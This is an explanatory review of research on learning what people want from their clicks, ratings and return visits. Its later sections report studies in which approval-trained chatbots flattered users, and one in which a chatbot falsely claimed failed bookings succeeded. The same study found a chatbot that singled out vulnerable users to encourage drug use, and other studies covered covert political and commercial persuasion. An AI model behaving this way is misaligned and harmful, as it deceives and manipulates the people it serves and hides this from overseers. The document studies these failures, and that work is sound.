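| More tempting | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
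| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.923 | 0.5 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 3 |

More tempting content and content that stays interesting for longer both raise the average session from 11 items to 14. The first cuts the value of a visit by three-quarters and the second raises it by more than a third, but a company that records only session length can't tell them apart. Padded content does harm without increasing impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

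If the company keeps making its content more tempting, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6. At that point the average visit lasts 15 items and has zero net value to the user. At p = 0.9 she would see nine unwanted items for a net value of −4, so she would stop coming. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to quitting "cold turkey".

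Stronger impulse isn't always harmful, because gripping content can also be better content. Suppose q stays at 0.9 and v rises linearly with p, starting at 1.5 when p is 0. The value of a visit then climbs from 5 to about 9.7 at p = 0.68, before falling to zero at about p = 0.93. Session length is therefore a good guide to the value of a visit only until p reaches 0.68. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly ideal for users if no content is very tempting and all of it has roughly equal value.

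The sudden exit depends on the user correctly predicting what a visit will be worth. Someone who always expects to watch "just one" video might keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off, and the company would not get even this late warning. The model also assumes that the thoughtful side's preferences are the person's real ones. That is a modelling choice, though most people who regret an evening of scrolling would probably agree with it.

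### Telling the cases apart

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence beyond session length. A company can count visitors, because more tempting content drives away people with better things to do, even as it keeps others for longer. It can also insert breaks, which give people held by impulse a chance to leave. Those who still want more will carry on, so frequent departures straight after a break suggest that the content is very tempting. If automatic playback greatly increases the viewing of celebrity gossip but has little effect on science videos, people probably watch the gossip more impulsively than the science videos.

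The company can also ask people how satisfied they were with a visit, but to detect the harm from more tempting content, it must compare the answers of people who saw that content with those of people who saw the original. With the more tempting content in the table, the average visit is worth only 1, but the longest visits are still the most valuable. Because q is greater than p, an exceptionally long visit is more likely to come from lasting interest than from a long run of impulse. If the company surveyed only people who saw the more tempting content, it could conclude that longer sessions are better.

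### Why more observation does not settle the question

These tests all assume something about how people err, for example that a break interrupts impulse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The paper models a person's behaviour, which is all an observer sees, as the result of two components: a *reward function*, which scores actions and outcomes by how much she wants them, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes.

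Suppose a reader opens celebrity gossip whenever the news app offers it. At least three explanations fit:

- She wants gossip and is good at choosing what she wants.
- She wants to avoid gossip but reliably chooses the opposite of what she wants.
- She has no preference and opens gossip out of fixed habit.

All three predict the same tap for every possible list of headlines, so further observation can't tell them apart. A short, general proof shows that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

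Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both what the reader wants and how she acts on it. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so the perverse reader is about as simple as the sensible one. The reader with no preferences is among the simplest of all, because her planner is little more than a list of what she does. A realistic description of someone's wants and particular biases is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. The other results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language.

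Most people would reject the perverse reader immediately. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. Under their result, a developer can still infer preferences, but only by starting with such assumptions. This applies to surveys too, because answering a question is also behaviour, and somebody has to assume that the answers are more considered than the clicks.

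The inversion problem that Kleinberg et al. describe, inferring a mental state from behaviour, goes well beyond self-control. For example, developers train software on radiologists' diagnoses to read X-rays, but they want the radiologists' best judgement. Studies suggest that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Software that predicted every diagnosis perfectly would therefore reproduce tired doctors' mistakes. Kleinberg et al. know of no such system that accounts for fatigue, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

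Correcting for fatigue requires that record and the assumption that a radiologist's diagnosis is closer to her real judgement when she is rested. The assumption is easy to accept because a diagnosis can be checked against evidence other than the doctor's behaviour. A news app could give less weight to taps at two in the morning, but it has no equivalent of a correct diagnosis to confirm that those taps are mistakes.

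### Anchoring behaviour to a trusted signal

A company may receive one kind of feedback that it trusts, but too rarely to use alone. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use such a signal, which they call an *anchor*, to interpret more common behaviour. They tested the method on Twitter notifications that recommended tweets, with three days of data from millions of users. It works as follows:

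1. Treat value as a hidden fact about each notification, which the user either valued or did not.
2. Choose an anchor and decide what it means. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.
3. Draw a diagram of how the actions depend on value and on each other. For example, a user has to open a tweet before she can reply to it.
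4. Use the logs to calculate how likely it is that she valued a notification, given everything she did with it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that users press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on none of the others. If they press it on 0.1% of the notifications they retweet, then they don't value 0.1/2 = 5% of the tweets they retweet and do value the other 95%.

This calculation goes wrong if an action itself makes people more likely to press the button. Suppose users press it on 1.2% of the notifications they click. The same reasoning would imply that they didn't value 1.2/2 = 60% of those notifications. But people often click to find out what a tweet is about before rejecting it. If users press the button on 4% of the notifications they click and don't value, the share they don't value is only 1.2/4 = 30%.

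Milli and colleagues ran into this problem. They started from a 50% chance that a user valued a notification, and in an early version of their model, most actions lowered this chance. The results changed considerably when they added a link from clicking and opening to the button.

| What the user did | Estimated chance of value without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification inside the app | 32% | 65% |
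| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a web link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

The final model also accounted for combinations of actions. A long stay in the app suggested a 91% chance of value if the user had opened the notification from her phone's home screen, but only 64% if she had clicked it inside the app, where she might have stayed anyway. A system that adds a fixed number of points for each action can't capture this difference.

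These figures look sensible, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the researchers added the link after seeing results that did not look sensible. They did not compare the estimates with what users said they valued, although they recommend such a test. To estimate how value affects clicking and opening, they compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. As they acknowledge, an algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value. In that case, the method would repeat part of the error it was designed to correct.

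The choice of anchor also limits what "value" means. The model treats a reply as strong evidence of value, though Milli and colleagues note that people sometimes reply in anger. Someone who gets drawn into an argument and later regrets it may never have pressed "See less often". Users who did press it knew they were giving an instruction, but probably didn't know that it would also help a model interpret everyone's clicks.

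Milli and colleagues considered using the favourite button as an anchor but found that people also used it to bookmark tweets or end conversations. The 2026 study of YouTube Shorts supports the general idea of relying on rarer signals, since it found likes, dislikes and surveys more informative than watch time. But the Meta chatbot said "bye" more often after training on hearts, which suggests that even a deliberate signal becomes less reliable when a developer optimises heavily for it.

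### Inferring value from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use the timing of people's return visits, rather than a trusted button, to separate impulse from considered preference. They assume that an impulsive session can make someone more likely to return for a short while, whereas a session they valued has this effect for longer.

They express this with a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. It was already a standard way to describe such sequences. At time t after a single session, a user's rate of return is

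μ + a₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

Here μ is her usual rate. The second term is the effect of impulse, and the third is the effect of considered value. a₁ and a₂ are the average numbers of extra visits each effect directly causes, and β₁ and β₂ determine how fast the effects fade. The method requires β₁ to be larger than β₂, so that impulse fades faster.

Suppose time is in days, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. One session consists of gossip and another of useful articles.

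| Session | a₁ (impulse) | a₂ (value) | Total extra visits | Extra visits per day, immediately afterwards | Extra visits per day, one day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.07 |
| Useful articles | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Each of the two sessions directly leads to half an extra visit on average, so a company that only counted returns over a month would rate them equally. But the gossip session has twice the effect of the other at first, and less than half its effect a day later. From many sessions with different content, the model learns what tends to bring a person back quickly and what has a lasting effect. The recommender then ranks items by the lasting effect alone.

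Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will reveal both effects if they fade at different speeds, the user has seen sufficiently varied content, and what the platform shows her doesn't depend on when she visited before. Many real platforms probably break the last condition, for example by saving their most attractive posts for people who have been away.

The experiments used only simulated users, who behaved exactly as the model assumes. The method recovered their preferences well, but some tests used about a million visits from one user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest combining data from similar people, which would make the method more practical but add the assumption that those people value the same things.

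A larger difficulty is that the mathematics only separates fast effects from slow ones, and the link between slow effects and value is assumed. Habits can last too, as the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggested, and Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave long-term addiction out of their model. A service can also be valuable without bringing anyone back. Someone who finds a job through a website may have no reason to visit it again for years.

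Evidence from real users is limited. The MovieLens recommender that learned from return visits did not clearly improve either visits or satisfaction. It didn't separate quick returns from later ones, so it wasn't a direct test of this method, but the result suggests that returns are not a good measure of value without such a separation. One advantage of return visits is that few people think of them as feedback, so users are unlikely to stay away just to influence their recommendations.

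### Recommending what people ideally want

A company can also ask people about their ideals and train a model to predict the answers. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people react to 52 posts of news articles. Participants rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers then trained separate models to predict the two ratings for ten of the articles from people's reactions to the other 42.

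In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to the 42 posts and received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get the article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

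The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have chosen different articles. If the three groups were about equal in size, the models agreed for roughly four people in ten, so actual and ideal preferences often led to the same choice. All figures below except those in the first row are averages on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
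|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt that the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. People who received ideal-preference recommendations also said they would pay 19% more for the service. Ten of the 11 predictions registered in advance were correct. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than random ones on every measure.

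This is good evidence that a model can learn to recommend articles that people judge more worthwhile, but weaker evidence that the articles made them better off. Someone who believes she ought to read about personal finance may also feel obliged to say that it did her good. Participants gave both answers in the same study, knowing that researchers would read them, and nobody checked whether they still agreed a week later. They also enjoyed the articles less, which is a drawback if enjoyment has any place in an ideal life.

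Participants said whether they were inclined to read each post now or save it for later, and the models used those responses, not unaware behaviour, to predict their ideals. It might be harder for an ordinary news app to predict ideals from taps and dwell time alone.

Newer studies have let people describe a whole feed instead of rating articles. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) is about recommenders that users can steer in natural language. In the 2026 study of feeds built from interviews, as in the work by Khambatta and colleagues, people often liked recommendations based on what they said they wanted, but the advantage in the 2026 study was far from universal.

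### When people ignore the better recommendation

In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, 60% of the people offered an ideal-preference recommendation declined it, even though they expected to get a random article instead. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, regardless of their choice. On a phone, the alternative would be another app designed to attract them, so a recommender that suggests only worthy items may do little good.

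Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, make this point with a story about one of the authors, who rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later without watching it. The author finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. In their model, every item has some *enrichment*, which is what the user really wants from it, and some *temptation*, its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

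choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

Suppose c is 0.3, so temptation matters more when she chooses. The recommender can offer her a documentary or a drama, and she could also do something else.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Studying for an exam | 10 | 3 | 5.1 |

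If she would otherwise be scrolling, she ignores the documentary when it is recommended and gets an enrichment of 1, while recommending the drama gives her 6. But if she would otherwise be studying, which is worth 10, the drama draws her away from it, so the recommender should offer the documentary, which she will ignore, or nothing. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knows all these quantities, but not which alternative is available at a given moment, should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment from what the user ends up doing. This model fits film and video sites better than social media feeds, where people see most posts without choosing them one by one.

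In practice, a platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation. Anwar and colleagues do this by comparing choices with ratings. They assume that enrichment has more weight in ratings because people reflect more when they rate. If that weight were 0.7, the documentary would score 6.9 and the drama 6.0, reversing the order of their choice scores. The platform could then infer that the drama owes more of its popularity to temptation than the documentary does.

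The assumption seems reasonable for films, but it may fail for a rating that someone taps in irritation or gives to look cultured. It is also normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since the ratings and choices alone don't show which is closer to what the person really wants. The platform must also learn about the person's alternatives, which are largely absent from its own logs.

Anwar and colleagues presented their method at a conference in 2025. It did better than recommenders based only on choices or only on enrichment, both in simulations and on MovieLens data. But nobody can observe enrichment directly, so the MovieLens test relied on estimates of it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) avoids this difficulty by testing recommenders on simulated travellers. The researchers can measure welfare exactly and include an ideal recommender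 that knows every traveller's preferences, but only because they wrote those preferences themselves.

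## What training on behaviour and approval does to models and users

Inferring what people want from their behaviour is harder if the system that learns from them also changes them. When a recommender or chatbot is trained on users' reactions, its developer picks a signal, such as taps, and trains the system to get more of it. The system then shows people different things, and the next round of training uses their reactions to those.

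Suppose a news app shows a reader 100 gossip stories and 100 science stories in a month. She taps 30% of the gossip and 20% of the science, so 60% of her taps are on gossip. If the app then matches its selection to her taps, 60% of next month's stories will be gossip, and 69% of her taps will be on gossip. If the app adjusts again, that share will rise to 77% the month after. She will seem to like gossip more each month, even though her tastes haven't changed.

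Dividing her taps by the number of stories she saw recovers the original 30% and 20%. But if her tastes do change, and months of gossip raise her tap rate for it to 40%, the corrected figure is also 40%. That accurately measures her present taste but doesn't show that the app helped produce it. A change that a system causes in what its users want is called an *induced preference shift*.

### Recommenders that shift preferences

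Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated such shifts and tested a way to limit them. Their model represents a user's preferences and an item's features as lists of numbers. The item's value to the user is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. If her preferences are 0.8 for science and 0.2 for gossip, a pure gossip story, with features of 0 for science and 1 for gossip, is worth 0.2 to her.

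A simulated user picks each item on a list with a probability proportional to e^(β × value) if all items are equally common, where β measures how predictable she is. Given two items whose values differ by 0.5, she picks the better one 62% of the time if β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 4. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's tastes. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by moving people towards tastes that made them predictable, and the simulated users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy.

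To decide which shifts are suspicious, a company needs something to compare them with. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines: the preferences a user started with, and those she would have developed with a feed of random items, which they call "natural" preferences. They then train the recommender to maximise

value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by natural preferences

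Suppose a gossip-heavy feed has changed the reader's preferences to 0.2 for science and 0.8 for gossip, while a random feed would have left them at 0.7 and 0.3. The penalised recommender now scores a gossip story at 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.3 and a science story at 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.7, so it would show her the science story. An ordinary recommender would show her the gossip.

The table gives the total value of what simulated users chose, measured by each set of preferences. "Immediate" recommenders maximise the next response, and "long-term" ones maximise the total over many responses.

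| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users would originally have seen no value in what they ended up choosing. The penalty prevented most of this shift in preferences, but it reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, though a company would probably not accept a drop that large easily.

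A real company can't observe preferences, so it would have to estimate them. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 sequences of ten choices each. It estimates a user's next preferences from her history, and is trained to make those estimates predict her next choice. The company can then simulate how her preferences would change under a new recommender before releasing it. In tests, the estimates ranked the long-term recommenders with and without the penalty correctly, but overstated the scores of the harmful ones. One unpenalised recommender had an estimated total score of 7.17 on the three measures, but its true score was 3.36.

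These results show that the method can work, but not that real recommenders behave this way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that the long-term recommender would gain from shifting preferences. They also had to assume how preferences lead to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation can't replace this kind of assumption. The baselines are debatable too. If a good recommender teaches someone to love jazz, the penalty treats her new taste as a possible harm, because she didn't have it before and a random feed wouldn't have led her to it.

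### Flattery in ChatGPT

A chatbot can also win approval by changing its manner. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April because it had made the model flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

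The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI gives no results for a version trained without the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the flattery they caused.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because they used the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The results were good, as expected for a model trained on thumbs ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the model because users seemed to like it.

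OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. This is plausible, because a thumbs-up given seconds after a compliment reflects only the user's enjoyment of it, and someone can enjoy a compliment but still lose trust in an adviser who praises everything.

### What more weight on hearts did at Meta

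Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence of causation. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight of the reward model that predicts hearts.

| | No weight | Moderate weight | Strong weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
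| Answers containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that, even with at least a million prompts per version, the true increase for the moderate version could be from about 1% to 19%. The increase for the strong version is much more certain, at 19% to 37%.

The strong version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. But farewells can't explain most of the extra hearts. Messages with "bye" had received hearts at twice the average rate, and if that stayed true, two more farewells per 100 messages would increase hearts by only about 2%. A more cheerful tone probably explains more of the increase. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

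The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot turns them down, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward. If Meta collected hearts from the strong version and trained a new reward model on them, that model would learn from conversations that the old one had already made more cheerful.

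Meta analysed these conversations in de-identified form under its terms of service. People who sent a heart knew they were reacting to an AI, but many may not have known that the heart could be used to train it.

### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

These changes in tone affected users in general. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked whether a chatbot could learn to behave badly only with people who reward it for doing so. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations over several rounds.

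In all four settings they tried, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds:

- With users who were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, it learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- With users who were unsure about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

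At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the first setting more realistic by having only some users reward it. Even when only 2% did, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage those users, while giving everyone else proper advice.

When a chatbot is trained on approval, a few users can be enough to teach it harmful behaviour. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up only if the chatbot encourages them to take drugs, and the other 980 only if it doesn't. A chatbot that never encourages drug use gets 98% approval, but one that can tell the groups apart can get 100%. A company that tracks only the average would hardly notice the change, although the chatbot now encourages its most vulnerable users to take drugs.

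Standard tests also failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model did no worse on tests of flattery and toxic language after training. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which improved the model's test scores but hardly reduced its harmful advice. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by questioning whether the weather was good enough for the trip.

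The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward bad advice. These users' backgrounds usually included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, though the effect remained without those hints. The experiment is strong evidence of what this kind of training can do if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but it can't show how common they are.

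### How people rate conversations that may harm them

Real ratings suggest that some people do approve of conversations that could harm them. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used an automated classifier to study conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They called a conversation potentially "disempowering" if it risked leading a user to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't really her own, or act against her own values. Among 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of false beliefs, which was the most common of the severe risks.

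Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings, and the pattern was similar across subjects. The share was also above average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs.

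The low ratings in those last cases are partly circular, because the signs often included regret, and people who say they regret something are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The high ratings for false beliefs are more worrying, because a user who thinks Claude has confirmed that the police are spying on her has no reason to complain unless she finds out it isn't true.

These ratings don't prove that people prefer the harmful part of such conversations, because each rating covers the whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The share of rated conversations with these risks also rose during 2025. Training on approval may have contributed, but the people giving ratings may also have changed or become more open about their problems. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

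A separate test suggests that Anthropic's training did little to encourage or correct disempowering answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. Choosing from more answers hardly changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The automated judge was noisy, so the true effect may be even smaller than measured.

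Behavioural signals could be even more misleading than ratings here. In about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it at once. "It wasn't me," one said. A system trained on whether users copied drafts or left them unedited would probably have counted many of these messages as successes.

### Writing assistants that shift opinions

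An assistant's suggestions can also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with this assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

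Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found similar shifts in attitude in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that the suggestions influenced them. Digital Watch reports in *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the effect, and that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did.

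According to Digital Watch, the researchers attribute the shift in opinion to people in effect writing the biased views themselves, which can make them believe what they have written. This may be only part of the explanation. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, and reports that it also occurred when people did not accept the suggested text. Reading the suggestions may therefore be enough to change someone's opinion. If so, an acceptance rate can't measure the influence, since someone can reject every suggestion and still move towards the assistant's view.

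The surveys came straight after the writing, so these results don't show how long the new opinions last. The participants could see the suggestions and presumably knew that software produced them, but most didn't notice the slant. If a developer later used the finished posts to learn the participants' opinions, the results would partly reflect the assistant's slant.

People also defer to an AI when it openly states its judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of cases when the system disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. Interacting with the system increased their own bias.

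### Covert and open persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could quietly change people's politics in everyday use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

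| | Shift in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a debate. The covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when they raised the subject, and many may seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy. In the writing experiments, everyone had to write about the issue. The small effect is good evidence about ordinary use, but it doesn't show that a covert argument is weak once someone has read it.

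The covert chatbot also followed a fixed instruction. A system trained on people's reactions could learn which arguments work on which people, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation did.

Hidden influence seems much stronger when people use a chatbot to make a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly chosen a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. The chatbot's persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which people chose those books.

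Steering people to a worse product is harder to defend than steering them between two decent books, when they may not mind much which one they get. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested chatbots with two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when it appeared to come from a bank with a disclosed interest in the outcome.

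Purchases and investments are usually among the more trustworthy behavioural signals, because users commit money to them. But nobody who understood the two funds would prefer the worse one, so choosing it is evidence of the chatbot's influence, not the user's preference. A shopping assistant trained on purchases would get the same reward for steering customers as for helping them.

### Which signals cause which failures

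The shift in users' tastes in Carroll and colleagues' simulation is a failure of implicit feedback. The recommender needed only people's choices, not their approval of the result. Ratings could have limited the damage if users had disliked their new tastes, but not if they had enjoyed them.

The farewells from Meta's chatbot came from training on heart ratings, which people often used to end a chat. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Training on conversation length would probably have had the opposite effect, because it would reward questions that keep people talking.

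Training on either ratings or behaviour can lead a model to flatter users. Ratings probably contributed to flattery in ChatGPT, but The Transmitter describes experiments, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which people trusted flattering answers more and were more likely to return to them. A company that trained on return visits instead of ratings could therefore also end up with a flattering model. Targeting requires only that some users react differently and that the model can recognise them, so it doesn't depend on ratings either, although Williams and colleagues tested only those.

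Both kinds of signal also fail when a user doesn't know that something went wrong. Someone who wrongly believes her flight is booked may press thumbs-up, and she will stop asking about it and close the app. The company could check the booking itself, or ask her a week later. Asking later would also reveal regret about a message she had sent, but not a false belief she still held.

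## Users who know that their behaviour trains a system

Users who know that a system learns from their behaviour can try to influence what it learns. Lauren Treiman, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, describes doing this in Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. She swipes past some videos quickly, or doesn't click on them at all, so that her feed will show fewer like them. A company that interprets her swipe as dislike may be wrong about whether she likes the video, even if it is right that she wants fewer like it in her feed.

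### Naive and strategic users

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, treat a user and a platform as players in a repeated game. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, use a simpler version, in which a user responds to T items in turn. Let U(Z, B) be what she gets from responding to item Z with behaviour B, such as watching to the end or pressing "like". A naive user picks the behaviour with the highest U(Z, B) for each item as it comes. A strategic user picks the way of behaving that she expects to give the highest total

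U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

given her beliefs about how her behaviour affects the items she will see later. If T is 1, nothing comes later and the two users behave identically.

Suppose an app offers a user a cat video worth 3 to her, and ten more videos will follow. She believes if she watches it, the next ten will all be about cats and worth only 1 each, because she will tire of them. If she skips it, she expects a mix of videos worth 2 each.

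Watch: 3 + 10 × 1 = 13

Skip: 0 + 10 × 2 = 20

A naive user watches the video, but a strategic user with the same tastes skips it. If the strategic user believed that the app learned only from likes, she would watch the video without liking it and expect a total of 3 + 20 = 23. Her behaviour depends on what she believes about the app, even if those beliefs are wrong.

The definitions also suggest a test for strategic behaviour. A naive user behaves the same way whatever she believes about the algorithm, and whether or not she expects further recommendations. If changing either belief changes how people respond to the same items, at least some of those people are not naive.

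### What a missing click means

Before showing a cat video, suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the user likes such videos. A naive user clicks 80% of the time if she does and 10% of the time if she doesn't. If she doesn't click, the chance that she likes cat videos is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

A strategic user who wants to avoid a flood of cats clicks only 30% of the time even if she likes them. For her, the same calculation gives

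0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 44%

A missing click is strong evidence of dislike from the naive user and hardly any evidence from the strategic one.

Collecting more data can make the mistake worse. Suppose the strategic user does like cat videos, and clicks on three of the ten the app shows her. A company that assumes she is naive would now put the chance that she likes them at about 1%, because a naive user who dislikes cat videos is much more likely to click on three of ten than one who likes them. A company that knew her strategy would put it at 82%.

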